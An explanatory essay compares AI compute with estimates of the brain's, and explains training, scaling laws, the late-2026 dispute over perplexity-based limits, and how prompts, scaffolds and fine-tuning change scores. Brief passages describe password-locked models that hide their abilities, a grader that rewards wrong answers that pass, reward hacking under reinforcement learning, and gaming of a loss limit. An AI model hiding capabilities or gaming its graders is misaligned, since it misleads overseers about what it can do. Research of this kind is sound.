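Epoch AI projected that from July 2026 Colossus 2 would have the computing power of 1.1 million H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so the site would perform about 1.1×10²¹ FLOP/s. ITPro's later article *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) gives Colossus 2 and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, a combined 2.12 million H100-equivalents in November. Epoch AI had expected about a million of those to be at Abilene, which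 would leave about 1.1 million at Colossus 2, consistent with the projection.

### Counting the world's AI chips

In August 2026, the New York Times reporters Satariano, Mozur and colleagues wrote that the world had about 20 million AI chips and was on pace for 200 million by the end of 2028. Later in the article, they describe the 200 million as "H100 equivalents", a measure of computing capacity. Epoch AI calculates H100 equivalents by comparing each chip's maximum 8-bit speed with that of an H100. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, and Google's older TPU v5e counts as 0.2.

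The figure of 20 million is Epoch AI's estimate of how many physical chips the five largest designers had shipped by late 2025. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to 19.3 million chips by the end of September 2025, with the capacity of 16.5 million H100s. *The State of AI Compute* (Cuofano, 2026) gives 21.3 million H100-equivalents for the end of that year. The number of chips was close to the number of H100-equivalents at that point because the many weaker chips still in the total offset the powerful new ones. Multiplying 20 million by 10¹⁵ FLOP/s therefore gives a fair estimate of the world's stock in late 2025, 2×10²² FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers.

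The number of chips and their total computing capacity will not stay close, because capacity is growing much faster. In the third quarter of 2025, the designers shipped 20% more chips than a year earlier but almost three times as much capacity. Applying the growth rate of capacity to the number of chips will therefore predict far too many chips.

By late 2026, the world's stock of AI chips was probably around 35 million H100-equivalents. In September, Epoch AI estimated that the 86 sites it tracked held 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. In November, ITPro reported that Epoch was tracking 96 sites, which held 15.8 million H100-equivalents. Dividing that by 44% gives 36 million, which is a little high if the ten added sites raised the share. All such totals are based on sales, so they may include chips that haven't been installed yet.

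### Brain-equivalents

The table divides each machine's speed by four estimates of one brain's computing power. The first three are the bottom, middle and top of Carlsmith's main range. The fourth is 10²¹, and he thought it unlikely that matching the brain would take more than that.

| Machine, date and precision | FLOP/s | Brains at 10¹³ | Brains at 10¹⁵ | Brains at 10¹⁷ | Brains at 10²¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
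| One B200 chip (2024, 16-bit, maximum) | 2.2×10¹⁵ | 220 | 2.2 | 0.022 | 0.000002 |
| LineShine (2026, 64-bit, measured) | 2.2×10¹⁸ | 220,000 | 2,200 | 22 | 0.002 |
| Colossus 2 (mid-2026, 16-bit, maximum) | 1.1×10²¹ | 110 million | 1.1 million | 11,000 | 1.1 |
| The world's AI chips (late 2025, 16-bit, maximum) | 2×10²² | 2 billion | 20 million | 200,000 | 20 |

Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of 100 million. Colossus 2, the largest data centre in the world, is only about 500,000 times as fast as a single B200 chip, so the choice of brain estimate affects the comparison more than the choice between these two machines.

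Numerical precision matters much less. Using 8-bit numbers would double the figures for AI chips, and that may be a fairer comparison because synapses are not very precise either. Using the late-2026 stock would raise the bottom row of the table by about three quarters.

### Why the table flatters the machines

Most of the speeds in the table are maximums. LineShine reached 80% of its theoretical maximum on the equation test, which favors fast arithmetic. On another test, designed to resemble data-heavy scientific work, it reached 2.2×10¹⁶ FLOP/s, a hundredth of its headline speed. That speed equals 22 brains on the middle estimate, but less than a quarter of a brain on the estimate of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

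AI chips slow down in much the same way because they must fetch a model's weights again for every token. A B200 can fetch 8 trillion bytes per second, or 16 trillion 4-bit weights. When it answers one user, it uses each weight it fetches for one multiplication and one addition, so it performs at most 3.2×10¹³ FLOP/s, less than half a percent of its 4-bit maximum. Companies recover much of the lost speed by serving many users at once, so the chip fetches each weight once for all of them.

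Memory is a tighter limit than computing power for a program that closely imitates the brain. Storing the strength of each of the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses in one byte would take 100,000 to 1 million gigabytes. A B200 has 180 gigabytes, so storing one brain would take about 560 to 5,600 B200s, even though a single B200 equals two brains on the middle estimate of computing power. If Colossus 2 consisted entirely of B200s, it would have about 440,000 and could store about 80 to 800 brains, compared with 1.1 million in the table. This limit may not apply to an AI model that does the same jobs in another way, because it may need far fewer weights than a brain has synapses, and many copies of the model can share one set of weights.

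Large models also run on many chips that must exchange data, so Epoch AI published an index in November 2026 that combines FLOP/s with memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, on this index, the world's capacity to run agents (models that take actions with tools over many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year. Computing capacity at 8 bits grew only 2.6-fold. FLOP/s alone therefore understated how much the hardware had improved for running agents. A data centre also seldom works as one giant machine, since its operators can divide it among many users and tasks.

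### Energy

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Colossus 2's computing hardware at 946 megawatts of power capacity, as much as 47 million brains use at 20 watts each. On the middle estimate of the brain's computing power, the site matches only 1.1 million brains, so it uses about 860 watts for each brain-equivalent, 43 times as much as a brain. (Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site has a larger power capacity, 1,037 megawatts.)

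Whether machines are more energy-efficient than the brain also depends on the estimate of the brain's computing power. If matching a brain takes 10¹³ FLOP/s, Colossus 2 uses less than 9 watts per brain-equivalent and is already more efficient than the brain. If it takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, Colossus 2 uses 86,000 watts. The two are equally efficient at about 2.3×10¹³ FLOP/s, which is near the bottom of Carlsmith's range, so the brain is probably still more efficient.

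The figure of 946 megawatts excludes cooling, which may add up to 40% at peak. It is also the most the hardware can draw, and a site does not always run at full load. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, and an error of that size is far too small to explain a 43-fold gap. Better chips may eventually close the gap. The B200 does roughly three times as much computation per watt as Nvidia's A100 from 2020, and at that rate of improvement the gap would close in about 14 years.

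### How fast computing capacity is growing

According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew about sixfold. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year included that surge because it covered the whole period since 2022. Epoch AI estimated that the total stock tripled during 2025.

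The largest sites have grown faster than total sales. Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months. The record for electrical power has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months since mid-2024, largely because newer chips do more computation per watt.

Growth may be slowing further. Epoch AI found signs of this in 2026, but they were not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Rubin chips arrive in large numbers. The forecast of 200 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028 also implies slower growth, about 2.1-fold a year from the end of 2025.

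Manufacturing is one likely limit. A single company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading AI chips, mainly in Taiwan, and another, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print their finest features. Epoch AI thought the supply of fast memory was perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025. Designers have also used up most of the easy gains from lower precision, since they have already gone from 32-bit numbers to 8 or 4 bits.

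Electricity, money and public opposition could also slow construction. Satariano and colleagues report protests over data centres' effects on power prices and water. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. However, Epoch AI concluded in a later study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

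### Which claims of parity hold

The safest claim is that the largest AI data centre can do more arithmetic per second than it takes to match one brain. This holds throughout Carlsmith's main range by a factor of at least 10,000, so it would remain true even if the hardware ran well below its maximum speed. If matching a brain takes 10²¹ FLOP/s, the claim is doubtful, because Colossus 2 would have to run at almost full speed.

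The combined maximum speed of the world's AI chips exceeds even the Landauer limit on how many bits one brain can erase per second, by a factor of about three, if one FLOP can replace each erased bit. It falls short only of the speeds estimated for the most detailed brain simulations, such as 10²⁵ FLOP/s for Sandberg and Bostrom's metabolome model.

Whether a single chip surpasses the brain depends on which estimate of the brain's computing power is used. A B200 has the computing power of 220 brains at the bottom of Carlsmith's range and about a fiftieth of a brain at the top.

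Machines have probably not passed the combined computing power of humanity. On the middle estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, 8 billion brains amount to 8×10²⁴ FLOP/s, about 230 times the combined maximum speed of the AI chips in use in late 2026. If the chips' combined speed kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would match humanity's in about six years. It would take less than one year at 10¹³ FLOP/s per brain and about eleven years at 10¹⁷, though growth may well slow before then.

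These comparisons do not measure ability, because Carlsmith's estimates assume that the machine already has the right software. In 2020, Fugaku had enough computing power for several brains even at the top of his range, but speed alone did not enable it to hold a conversation or plan a day's work. It still ranks ninth in the world at about the same speed, and what it could do today depends on the programs available to run on it.

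## How training turns computation into capability

Nobody knows how to write, line by line, a program that can hold a conversation. In training, a computer searches for weights that make such a program work. It needs a score to compare weights, and for language models the usual score is how well the model predicts the next token of existing text.

Suppose a text contains the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 20%. Its error on that token, called the loss, is −ln 0.20, or 1.61. The computer works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. If the probability of "Paris" rises to 21%, the loss falls to 1.56. A single adjustment has little effect, but training repeats the process over trillions of tokens.

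Predicting varied text well requires many abilities. For example, a model could learn to complete "4,817 + 2,296 =" with 7,113 by memorising the answer. But there are far too many sums to memorise, so weights that carry out addition will eventually score better than weights that store answers.

Predicting text well is also equivalent to compressing it, because a compressor saves space by giving short codes to whatever it predicts will come next. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, centres his account of AI on this equivalence in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (OpenAI, 22 November 2026). In his simplified description, developers build a large computer, use it to train a compressor on a huge body of data, and then apply other techniques to draw out the abilities the compressor has acquired.

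### The cost of a training run

The training compute for a language model follows a simple rule:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of weights (also called parameters), and D is the number of training tokens. To process one token, the computer multiplies by each weight once and adds the result to a running total, which takes 2 FLOP per weight. Working backwards from the error to find how each weight should change takes about 4 more FLOP per weight.

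A model with 10¹¹ parameters that trains on 2×10¹² tokens therefore needs:

6 × 10¹¹ × 2×10¹² = 1.2×10²⁴ FLOP

An H100 chip running at 40% of its maximum speed would take about 95 years to complete this training run, and 10,000 of them would take three and a half days. Running the finished model takes only 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, or 2×10¹¹ FLOP per token.

The rule is approximate. It leaves out the arithmetic that relates the tokens of a passage to one another, which becomes significant for long texts. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and for these models N should count only the parameters in use. Training beyond text prediction, such as reinforcement learning, adds more computation.

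### A training run and a human life

A brain that performed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's middle estimate, would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years. That is close to the computation used in the training run above. Carlsmith's main range of estimates would give a total between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP over the same period. The 2020 biological-anchors forecast used a lifetime total like this as one of its reference points.

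The brain and the model learn from very different data. At three quarters of a word per token, 2×10¹² tokens are about 1.5 trillion words. Someone who listened to speech at 150 words a minute for the whole 10⁹ seconds would hear 2.5 billion words, one 600th as many. But a person also learns by seeing, touching and moving, for example by watching a cup fall off a table, whereas a model trained only on text can learn about such events only from written descriptions.

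Equal amounts of computation can also produce very different abilities. The model learns facts from more books than anyone could read, in dozens of languages, while the person can make breakfast in an unfamiliar kitchen.

The comparison suggests that a shortage of computation need not prevent a machine from learning as much as a person, because the brain does so with perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP. But a training run of that size may not produce a machine with adult abilities. Evolution shaped the structure of a newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years, and the lifetime total leaves that out. Carlsmith's estimate also assumes the right software, which here would have to include the brain's way of learning, and nobody knows how to write that. The model needs hundreds of times more words than a person, so it probably learns from language much less efficiently, although a person also learns through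 the senses.

### What scaling laws predict

Before paying for a large training run, a developer wants to know how good the model will be. Scaling laws give part of the answer. Kempner Institute's *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* describes them as relationships, found by experiment, that predict a model's loss from its number of parameters and the size of its training dataset. It traces some of the rush to build larger models to work by Jared Kaplan, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and his colleagues, who noticed how regular these relationships were. In its simplest form, a scaling law says:

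loss = floor + a × C⁻ᵇ

The floor is the error that would remain even with a perfect model, since no one can predict every word a writer will choose. Developers find the values of a and b by training small models and fitting a curve to their losses. If b is 0.05, for example, ten times more training compute removes about 11% of the loss above the floor, and halving the loss above the floor takes about a million times more compute. The returns diminish so steadily that a developer can forecast the loss of a large run from much smaller ones. The same method helps developers choose between a larger model and more training text when the budget covers only one.

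Scaling laws are much less useful for predicting particular skills than for predicting loss, because loss is an average over all tokens and a skill may affect very few of them. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a hard multiplication, and a new model gives the right answer a probability of nearly 100% where the old one gave 1%. The new model gets almost all of these multiplications right instead of almost none, but this improvement lowers its average loss by less than 0.0005.

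Models do no better than guessing at some skills until the loss drops below a certain value, and then they improve quickly. When researchers tried to extend scaling laws from loss to scores on particular tests, they found predictable trends in only a minority of cases. A developer may therefore predict its next model's loss quite accurately and still be surprised by what the model can do.

### The dispute over perplexity

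In late 2026 the question of how much loss reveals about ability became a matter of policy. Perplexity is another way to express loss:

perplexity = e^loss

Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that a language model is in effect choosing between. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which equals the loss. Its figure for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, was about 0.99, which corresponds to a perplexity of 2.7 if the company uses natural logarithms.

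Pachocki argued that very different abilities had appeared as this one measure fell. GPT-3.5, at 0.99, could converse fluently. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of written step-by-step reasoning. Below 0.8, OpenAI's models developed powerful skills in cybersecurity and mathematics. He proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they had reached specific milestones in understanding and monitoring AI.

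Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Perplexity is poorly suited to setting such limits because it has no established human level. Pachocki gave no perplexity for a person, and such a figure would mean little, because skilled programmers do not work by assigning probabilities to the next token in a file. A limit on perplexity could slow the growth of AI abilities, but perplexity alone could not show when a model had passed human ability at anything.

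On 4 December, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and argued that loss was a poor basis for a limit, mainly because pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. In that later stage, a model learns from scores on its own attempts at tasks. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reported the figures that Kaplan used, which compare the loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines results from many benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules) into one number.

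| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with large amounts of reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Both scored far higher than GPT-4o, although their loss was almost the same. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

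Since the start of 2026, the two measures have also diverged in the other direction. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the exchange, cites an analysis by the AI evaluation group METR, which found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling roughly 4 to 10 times faster than before, while the capabilities index had not sped up to the same extent. This finding fits somewhat poorly with Pachocki's expectation that small improvements will matter more as loss approaches its floor. However, the index may miss some of the gains because it only covers abilities that existing benchmarks test.

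Comparing companies is harder still because their models divide text into tokens differently, and a model that uses longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions. Companies also test on different text, and Pachocki's figures come from OpenAI's internal code. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi quotes one direct comparison, in which Microsoft ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test data, with the same division into tokens, and got 0.819. Microsoft's AI chief suggested that companies could measure error per byte of text, which does not depend on how a model divides it.

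Kaplan's other objections concerned how companies would respond to a limit. According to 凤凰网, he argued that a developer could make its pretraining loss look worse and lose almost nothing, because customers pay for the finished product. It could do this, for instance, by changing how quickly the weights adjust near the end of training. A limit might also push developers towards smaller pretrained models with heavier reinforcement learning. Kaplan thought this could be less safe, since intense training on a badly designed score can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of the intended goal.

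The two sides agree on most of the facts. Pachocki himself had listed as one of perplexity's weaknesses that it doesn't count advances outside pretraining. They disagree about how to interpret those advances. Pachocki describes the later techniques as eliciting abilities that pretraining has already created, while in Kaplan's figures, reinforcement learning is a separate source of capability. The table is compatible with both views, because no one has a way to measure an ability that a model has but cannot yet show. The table does establish that loss alone is a poor guide to what a finished model can do. thezvi makes the same point about OpenAI, whose models improved enormously in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 while the loss barely changed.

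### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Developers can also get more from the same amount of computation. Algorithmic progress means finding methods that reach a given level of capability with less training compute, such as better network designs, better data or better ways to adjust the weights. Effective compute combines the two sources of improvement:

effective compute = training compute × gain in efficiency since a chosen date

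If methods have become three times as efficient since that date, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP has an effective compute of 3×10²⁶.

No one can measure the gain in efficiency directly, so Epoch AI estimates it by combining the trend in its capabilities index with data on how much compute developers used to train each model, then statistically separating the contribution of efficiency from that of compute. Any error in the compute figures carries over into the estimate. If outsiders think a model took 3×10²⁶ FLOP to train when it took 10²⁶, they will underestimate its training efficiency by a factor of three.

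Errors of this size occur because developers usually keep their training compute secret. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the state of the art, and that many took considerably less. On the middle estimate of the brain's computing power, a training run below 10²⁶ FLOP uses less computation than a human brain would perform in 100 lifetimes. Colossus 2 could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 25 hours at its maximum speed.

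Replying in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov revised his earlier guess that the Claude Opus 4 models each took about 3×10²⁶ FLOP, the work of some 50,000 H100s. He now thought 25,000 H100s more likely. He also pointed out that a claim about "most" models does not rule out that the largest ones used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. He guessed that methods introduced in 2026 had multiplied effective compute by about three. This is an outsider's inference from the published loss curves and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

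The evidence that progress as a whole has accelerated is stronger. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that from April 2024 the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast as in the previous two years. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a stronger emphasis on reinforcement learning. This timing doesn't show how much of the acceleration came from better methods and how much from more computation, because reinforcement learning itself uses a lot of computation.

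Kaplan and Pachocki explain the recent gains somewhat differently. Kaplan, as 凤凰网 reports, said that algorithmic progress had become the main source of growth in capability. He thought a developer might stay at the frontier without any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. Pachocki attributed the steep fall in OpenAI's loss during 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to AI systems that automated parts of the work. thezvi mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the shape of OpenAI's curve was partly an artifact of measurement, though thezvi doubted it.

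The disagreement is partly about which computation to count. The figure for a single training run excludes failed experiments and much of the research that led to the final method. Kaplan acknowledged that computation is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it to run experiments and generate training data. If better methods come from running thousands of experiments, then some algorithmic progress is the result of earlier computation.

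Effective compute also depends on which ability a researcher measures. Between GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI's methods produced almost no gain in text prediction but a gain of 22 points on the capability index. Effective compute therefore hardly changed when measured by loss but increased greatly when measured by the index. A single multiplier is convenient for forecasts, but it doesn't show when a new method greatly improves one skill without changing another.

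### Why training works best where answers can be checked

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the computer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The method depends on the grader, but it can reward a solution that no one has written down, whereas predicting text teaches a model to continue what people have written.

Computers can reliably grade work in mathematics and programming. They can compare a final answer with the known one, run a program against a set of tests, or check a formal proof step by step, and they can do this millions of times. They can't grade a company strategy this way, because its results take years to arrive and depend on much besides the strategy. Developers can ask people to rate the strategy, or train another model to imitate those ratings, but a persuasive bad strategy may then get a high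 score.

Even a small error rate in the grader can badly distort training on hard tasks. Suppose a model solves one problem in ten, and the grader accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it will reward 100 correct answers and 45 wrong ones, so training still mostly reinforces correct answers. If the problems are so hard that the model solves only one in 1,000, the grader will reward one correct answer and about 50 wrong ones. The model will then learn mainly how to produce wrong answers that pass. A proof checker that never accepts a false proof avoids this problem, but training still can't begin until the model occasionally succeeds.

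OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026 shows how useful checkable answers are. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts on the results it considered significant. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science, and a resolution of the free group factor problem, which had been open since the 1940s. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the model solved or made progress on 372 problems, about 9% of those attempted.

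The manuscripts outnumber the problems because one family of manuscripts can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. OpenAI grouped the manuscripts into 372 such families, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. If all 4,000 attempts used that much, the total would be about 12,000 hours of thinking, or less than a year and a half on a single such service running continuously.

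A success rate of 9% is very good for research mathematics, although it would be disastrous for an accountant or a surgeon. A failed attempt at a proof wastes only computing time, as long as someone can recognize that it failed. OpenAI released many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. It acknowledged that some of the others might contain errors.

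The release does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Pachocki linked OpenAI's breakthroughs in mathematics to a pretrained model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, saying they began once the company switched to it. thezvi replied that the lower perplexity need not have caused the jump, since the models were improving in many ways at once. Pretraining and reinforcement learning probably both contributed. A stronger pretrained model solves more hard problems to begin with, which gives reinforcement learning more successes to build on.

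### Moravec's paradox

Abilities that seem advanced in people can therefore be easier to train than ordinary ones. Hans Moravec, who estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, made a similar observation in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Others named this Moravec's paradox.

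Moravec's explanation was that animals have had hundreds of millions of years to evolve the ability to see and move, while abstract reasoning is recent and takes people effort. The older skills feel easy because the brain has elaborate machinery for them. On this view, how hard a task is for a person is a poor guide to how much computation it takes.

Training has changed the paradox but not removed it. Recognising objects in photographs was once a typical task that was easy for people and hard for machines, but machines could be trained to do it once the internet supplied millions of labelled pictures. Physical work has no comparable supply of data. Written descriptions of folding a shirt, for example, don't record the forces that people's fingers apply.

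Practice is slow as well. If a robot needs two minutes to fold a shirt, a million attempts will take it almost four years nonstop, and someone has to crumple the shirt again each time. A mathematics model can make thousands of attempts at once on ordinary chips. Simulation helps robots learn to walk, where the physics is fairly simple, but soft cloth and slippery dishes are harder to simulate accurately. Grading is also harder, because no checker for a well-folded shirt is as dependable as Lean is for a proof.

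Driving is an intermediate case. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, an essay from August 2025, asks how teenagers learn to drive 10,000 times faster than Waymo, the company that runs driverless taxis. Part of the answer must be that the comparison counts experience only from the first driving lesson. By then a teenager has spent some sixteen years watching things move, judging distances and guessing what other people will do next. Waymo's taxis show that machines can also learn to drive, but they need far more driving experience than a teenager does.

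## How instructions, tools and thinking time change what a model can do

A test score depends on both the model and the test conditions. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, with the standard test software. With the same weights, it scored 100% when the software let it keep its earlier reasoning. Researchers call getting a trained model to show what it can do "elicitation", and the methods range from a clearer request to a little extra training.

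### Competence and performance

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, which is what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. A tired person may lose track of a long sentence and end it ungrammatically, then notice the mistake on reading it back. The person knows the grammar but made the mistake because of limited memory or attention.

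In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that people and machines with similar knowledge may still give different answers because they work under different constraints. For example, image-recognition programs sometimes confidently label a picture as an animal when it looks like static to people. The program has to choose from a fixed list of labels, which may not include "static". When Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou asked people to guess which label a program had chosen, they did much better than chance. To make comparisons fairer, Firestone recommended that researchers give people and machines the same limits or fit the task to each.

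Nobody can observe a language model's competence directly. Testers can only vary the conditions and see how far the score moves.

### Instructions, examples and thinking time

The easiest way to get better results from a model is to improve the request. Two finished examples can show a format and a standard that are tedious to describe, and they add only the tokens the model has to read. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic problems, and a version of GPT-3 raised its score from 17.7% to 78.7%.

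The sentence helped because a model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token. That leaves little for working out 23 × 47 if the next token must be the answer. If the model first writes 23 × 40 = 920 and 23 × 7 = 161, it only has to add 920 and 161.

Telling a model to think step by step has lost most of its value, since developers now train models to reason before they answer. In 2025 Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and colleagues found that giving such models this instruction made them slower and improved accuracy little or not at all. Clear instructions still matter because they convey what the user wants. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what it has been asked to do. He found the model most useful when the user set up the work to require little judgment.

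Developers can also let a model reason for longer. A model with 10¹¹ parameters uses about 2×10¹¹ FLOP per token, so a 100-token answer takes about 2×10¹³ FLOP. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the total is about 10¹⁶ FLOP, or 500 times as much. On Carlsmith's middle estimate, a brain performs that many operations in ten seconds. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) credits longer thinking with particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. However, on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, scores typically level off as thinking time increases.

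### Tools and scaffolds

Some things are easier to look up or calculate than to think through, so developers give models search engines, calculators and places to run code. The software around the model, called the scaffold, controls which tools the model can use, what it remembers and how it checks its work.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, describes how the model played the benchmark's games in a scaffold that let it run code. In one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find its way around. It then wrote others to handle combat and to predict where the patrols would go, and a script to compare its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people who played the games for comparison had no code interpreter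 or even a scratch pad.

A scaffold can also make a model revise its work. In a refinement loop, the model proposes a solution, the scaffold tests it, and the model tries again after seeing the errors. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) treats these loops as the defining theme of 2025. Late that year, the company Poetiq built one around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The loop raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark of static visual puzzles, from 31% to 54%, but the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to about $31.

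Large projects cost far more. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment in which Claude agents built a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. The experiment cost about $20,000 and needed substantial scaffolding. Repeating it hundreds of times would be too expensive, so benchmarks usually give models much smaller budgets. The choice of scaffold also affects results on tests of freelance jobs.

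### Repeated attempts

A model's output varies from one attempt to the next, so a model that fails once may succeed on another try. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. The chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which gives:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and a 99.5% chance in 50. The cost rises in proportion to the number of attempts.

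A correct answer among 50 is useful only if someone can find it. A set of tests may identify a correct computer program, and a proof checker will identify a correct formal proof. If there is no way to tell good answers from bad, the user has to pick one at random and is back to a 10% chance of being right. Choosing the most common answer helps when the wrong answers differ from one another, but it makes matters worse when the model keeps making the same mistake, because that mistake is then the answer chosen. On hard problems, most of the answers an unreliable checker accepts may be wrong, which is also the problem with an unreliable grader in reinforcement learning.

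The formula also assumes that every problem is equally hard. Bradley Brown and colleagues tested this in 2024 with a model that fixed 15.9% of a set of real software faults on its first attempt. The formula would predict that the model could fix practically 100% of them with 250 attempts, but it fixed 56%. The model found some faults easy to fix and almost never fixed others, however often it tried.

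Readers of test results therefore need to know how many attempts a score allowed. The programmer Simon Willison noted that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.2% "within four attempts" on a test of analysing compiled programs. A model that solved each problem only 70% of the time could reach that score. Testers can also require success on every attempt. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions about spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts. Its average on a single attempt must have been between 62.5% and 91%, depending on how much the questions varied in difficulty. An accountant who will run the model once and trust the result should care more about success on all five attempts than about success on at least one.

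### Light further training

A developer can also fine-tune a model, which means adjusting its weights slightly using a small number of examples. Fine-tuning can teach a new skill or bring out one the model already had. Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues demonstrated the second effect in 2024. They trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the request contained a password, so an ordinary test without the password would have missed the hidden ability. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored it fully, and so few examples could hardly have taught the whole skill.

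Fine-tuning requires good examples and either access to the model's weights or a developer who offers fine-tuning as a service. Tom Davidson, Jean-Stanislas Denain and colleagues estimated in 2023 that it typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

The same paper tried to compare all these methods by estimating how much more training compute a developer would have needed to raise a benchmark score by the same amount. Most of the methods surveyed were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold one. These figures are now dated, because they describe the models of the time on particular tests. Developers have since trained step-by-step reasoning into the models, for example, so a user who asks for it today gains little. The gains from different methods also can't simply be multiplied together.

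### One benchmark, two setups

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows how much conditions can affect what a model can do. The ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) to test how well agents learn in unfamiliar surroundings. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and can take certain actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. People with no preparation solved every game.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the rule for each level:

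score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², with a maximum of 1

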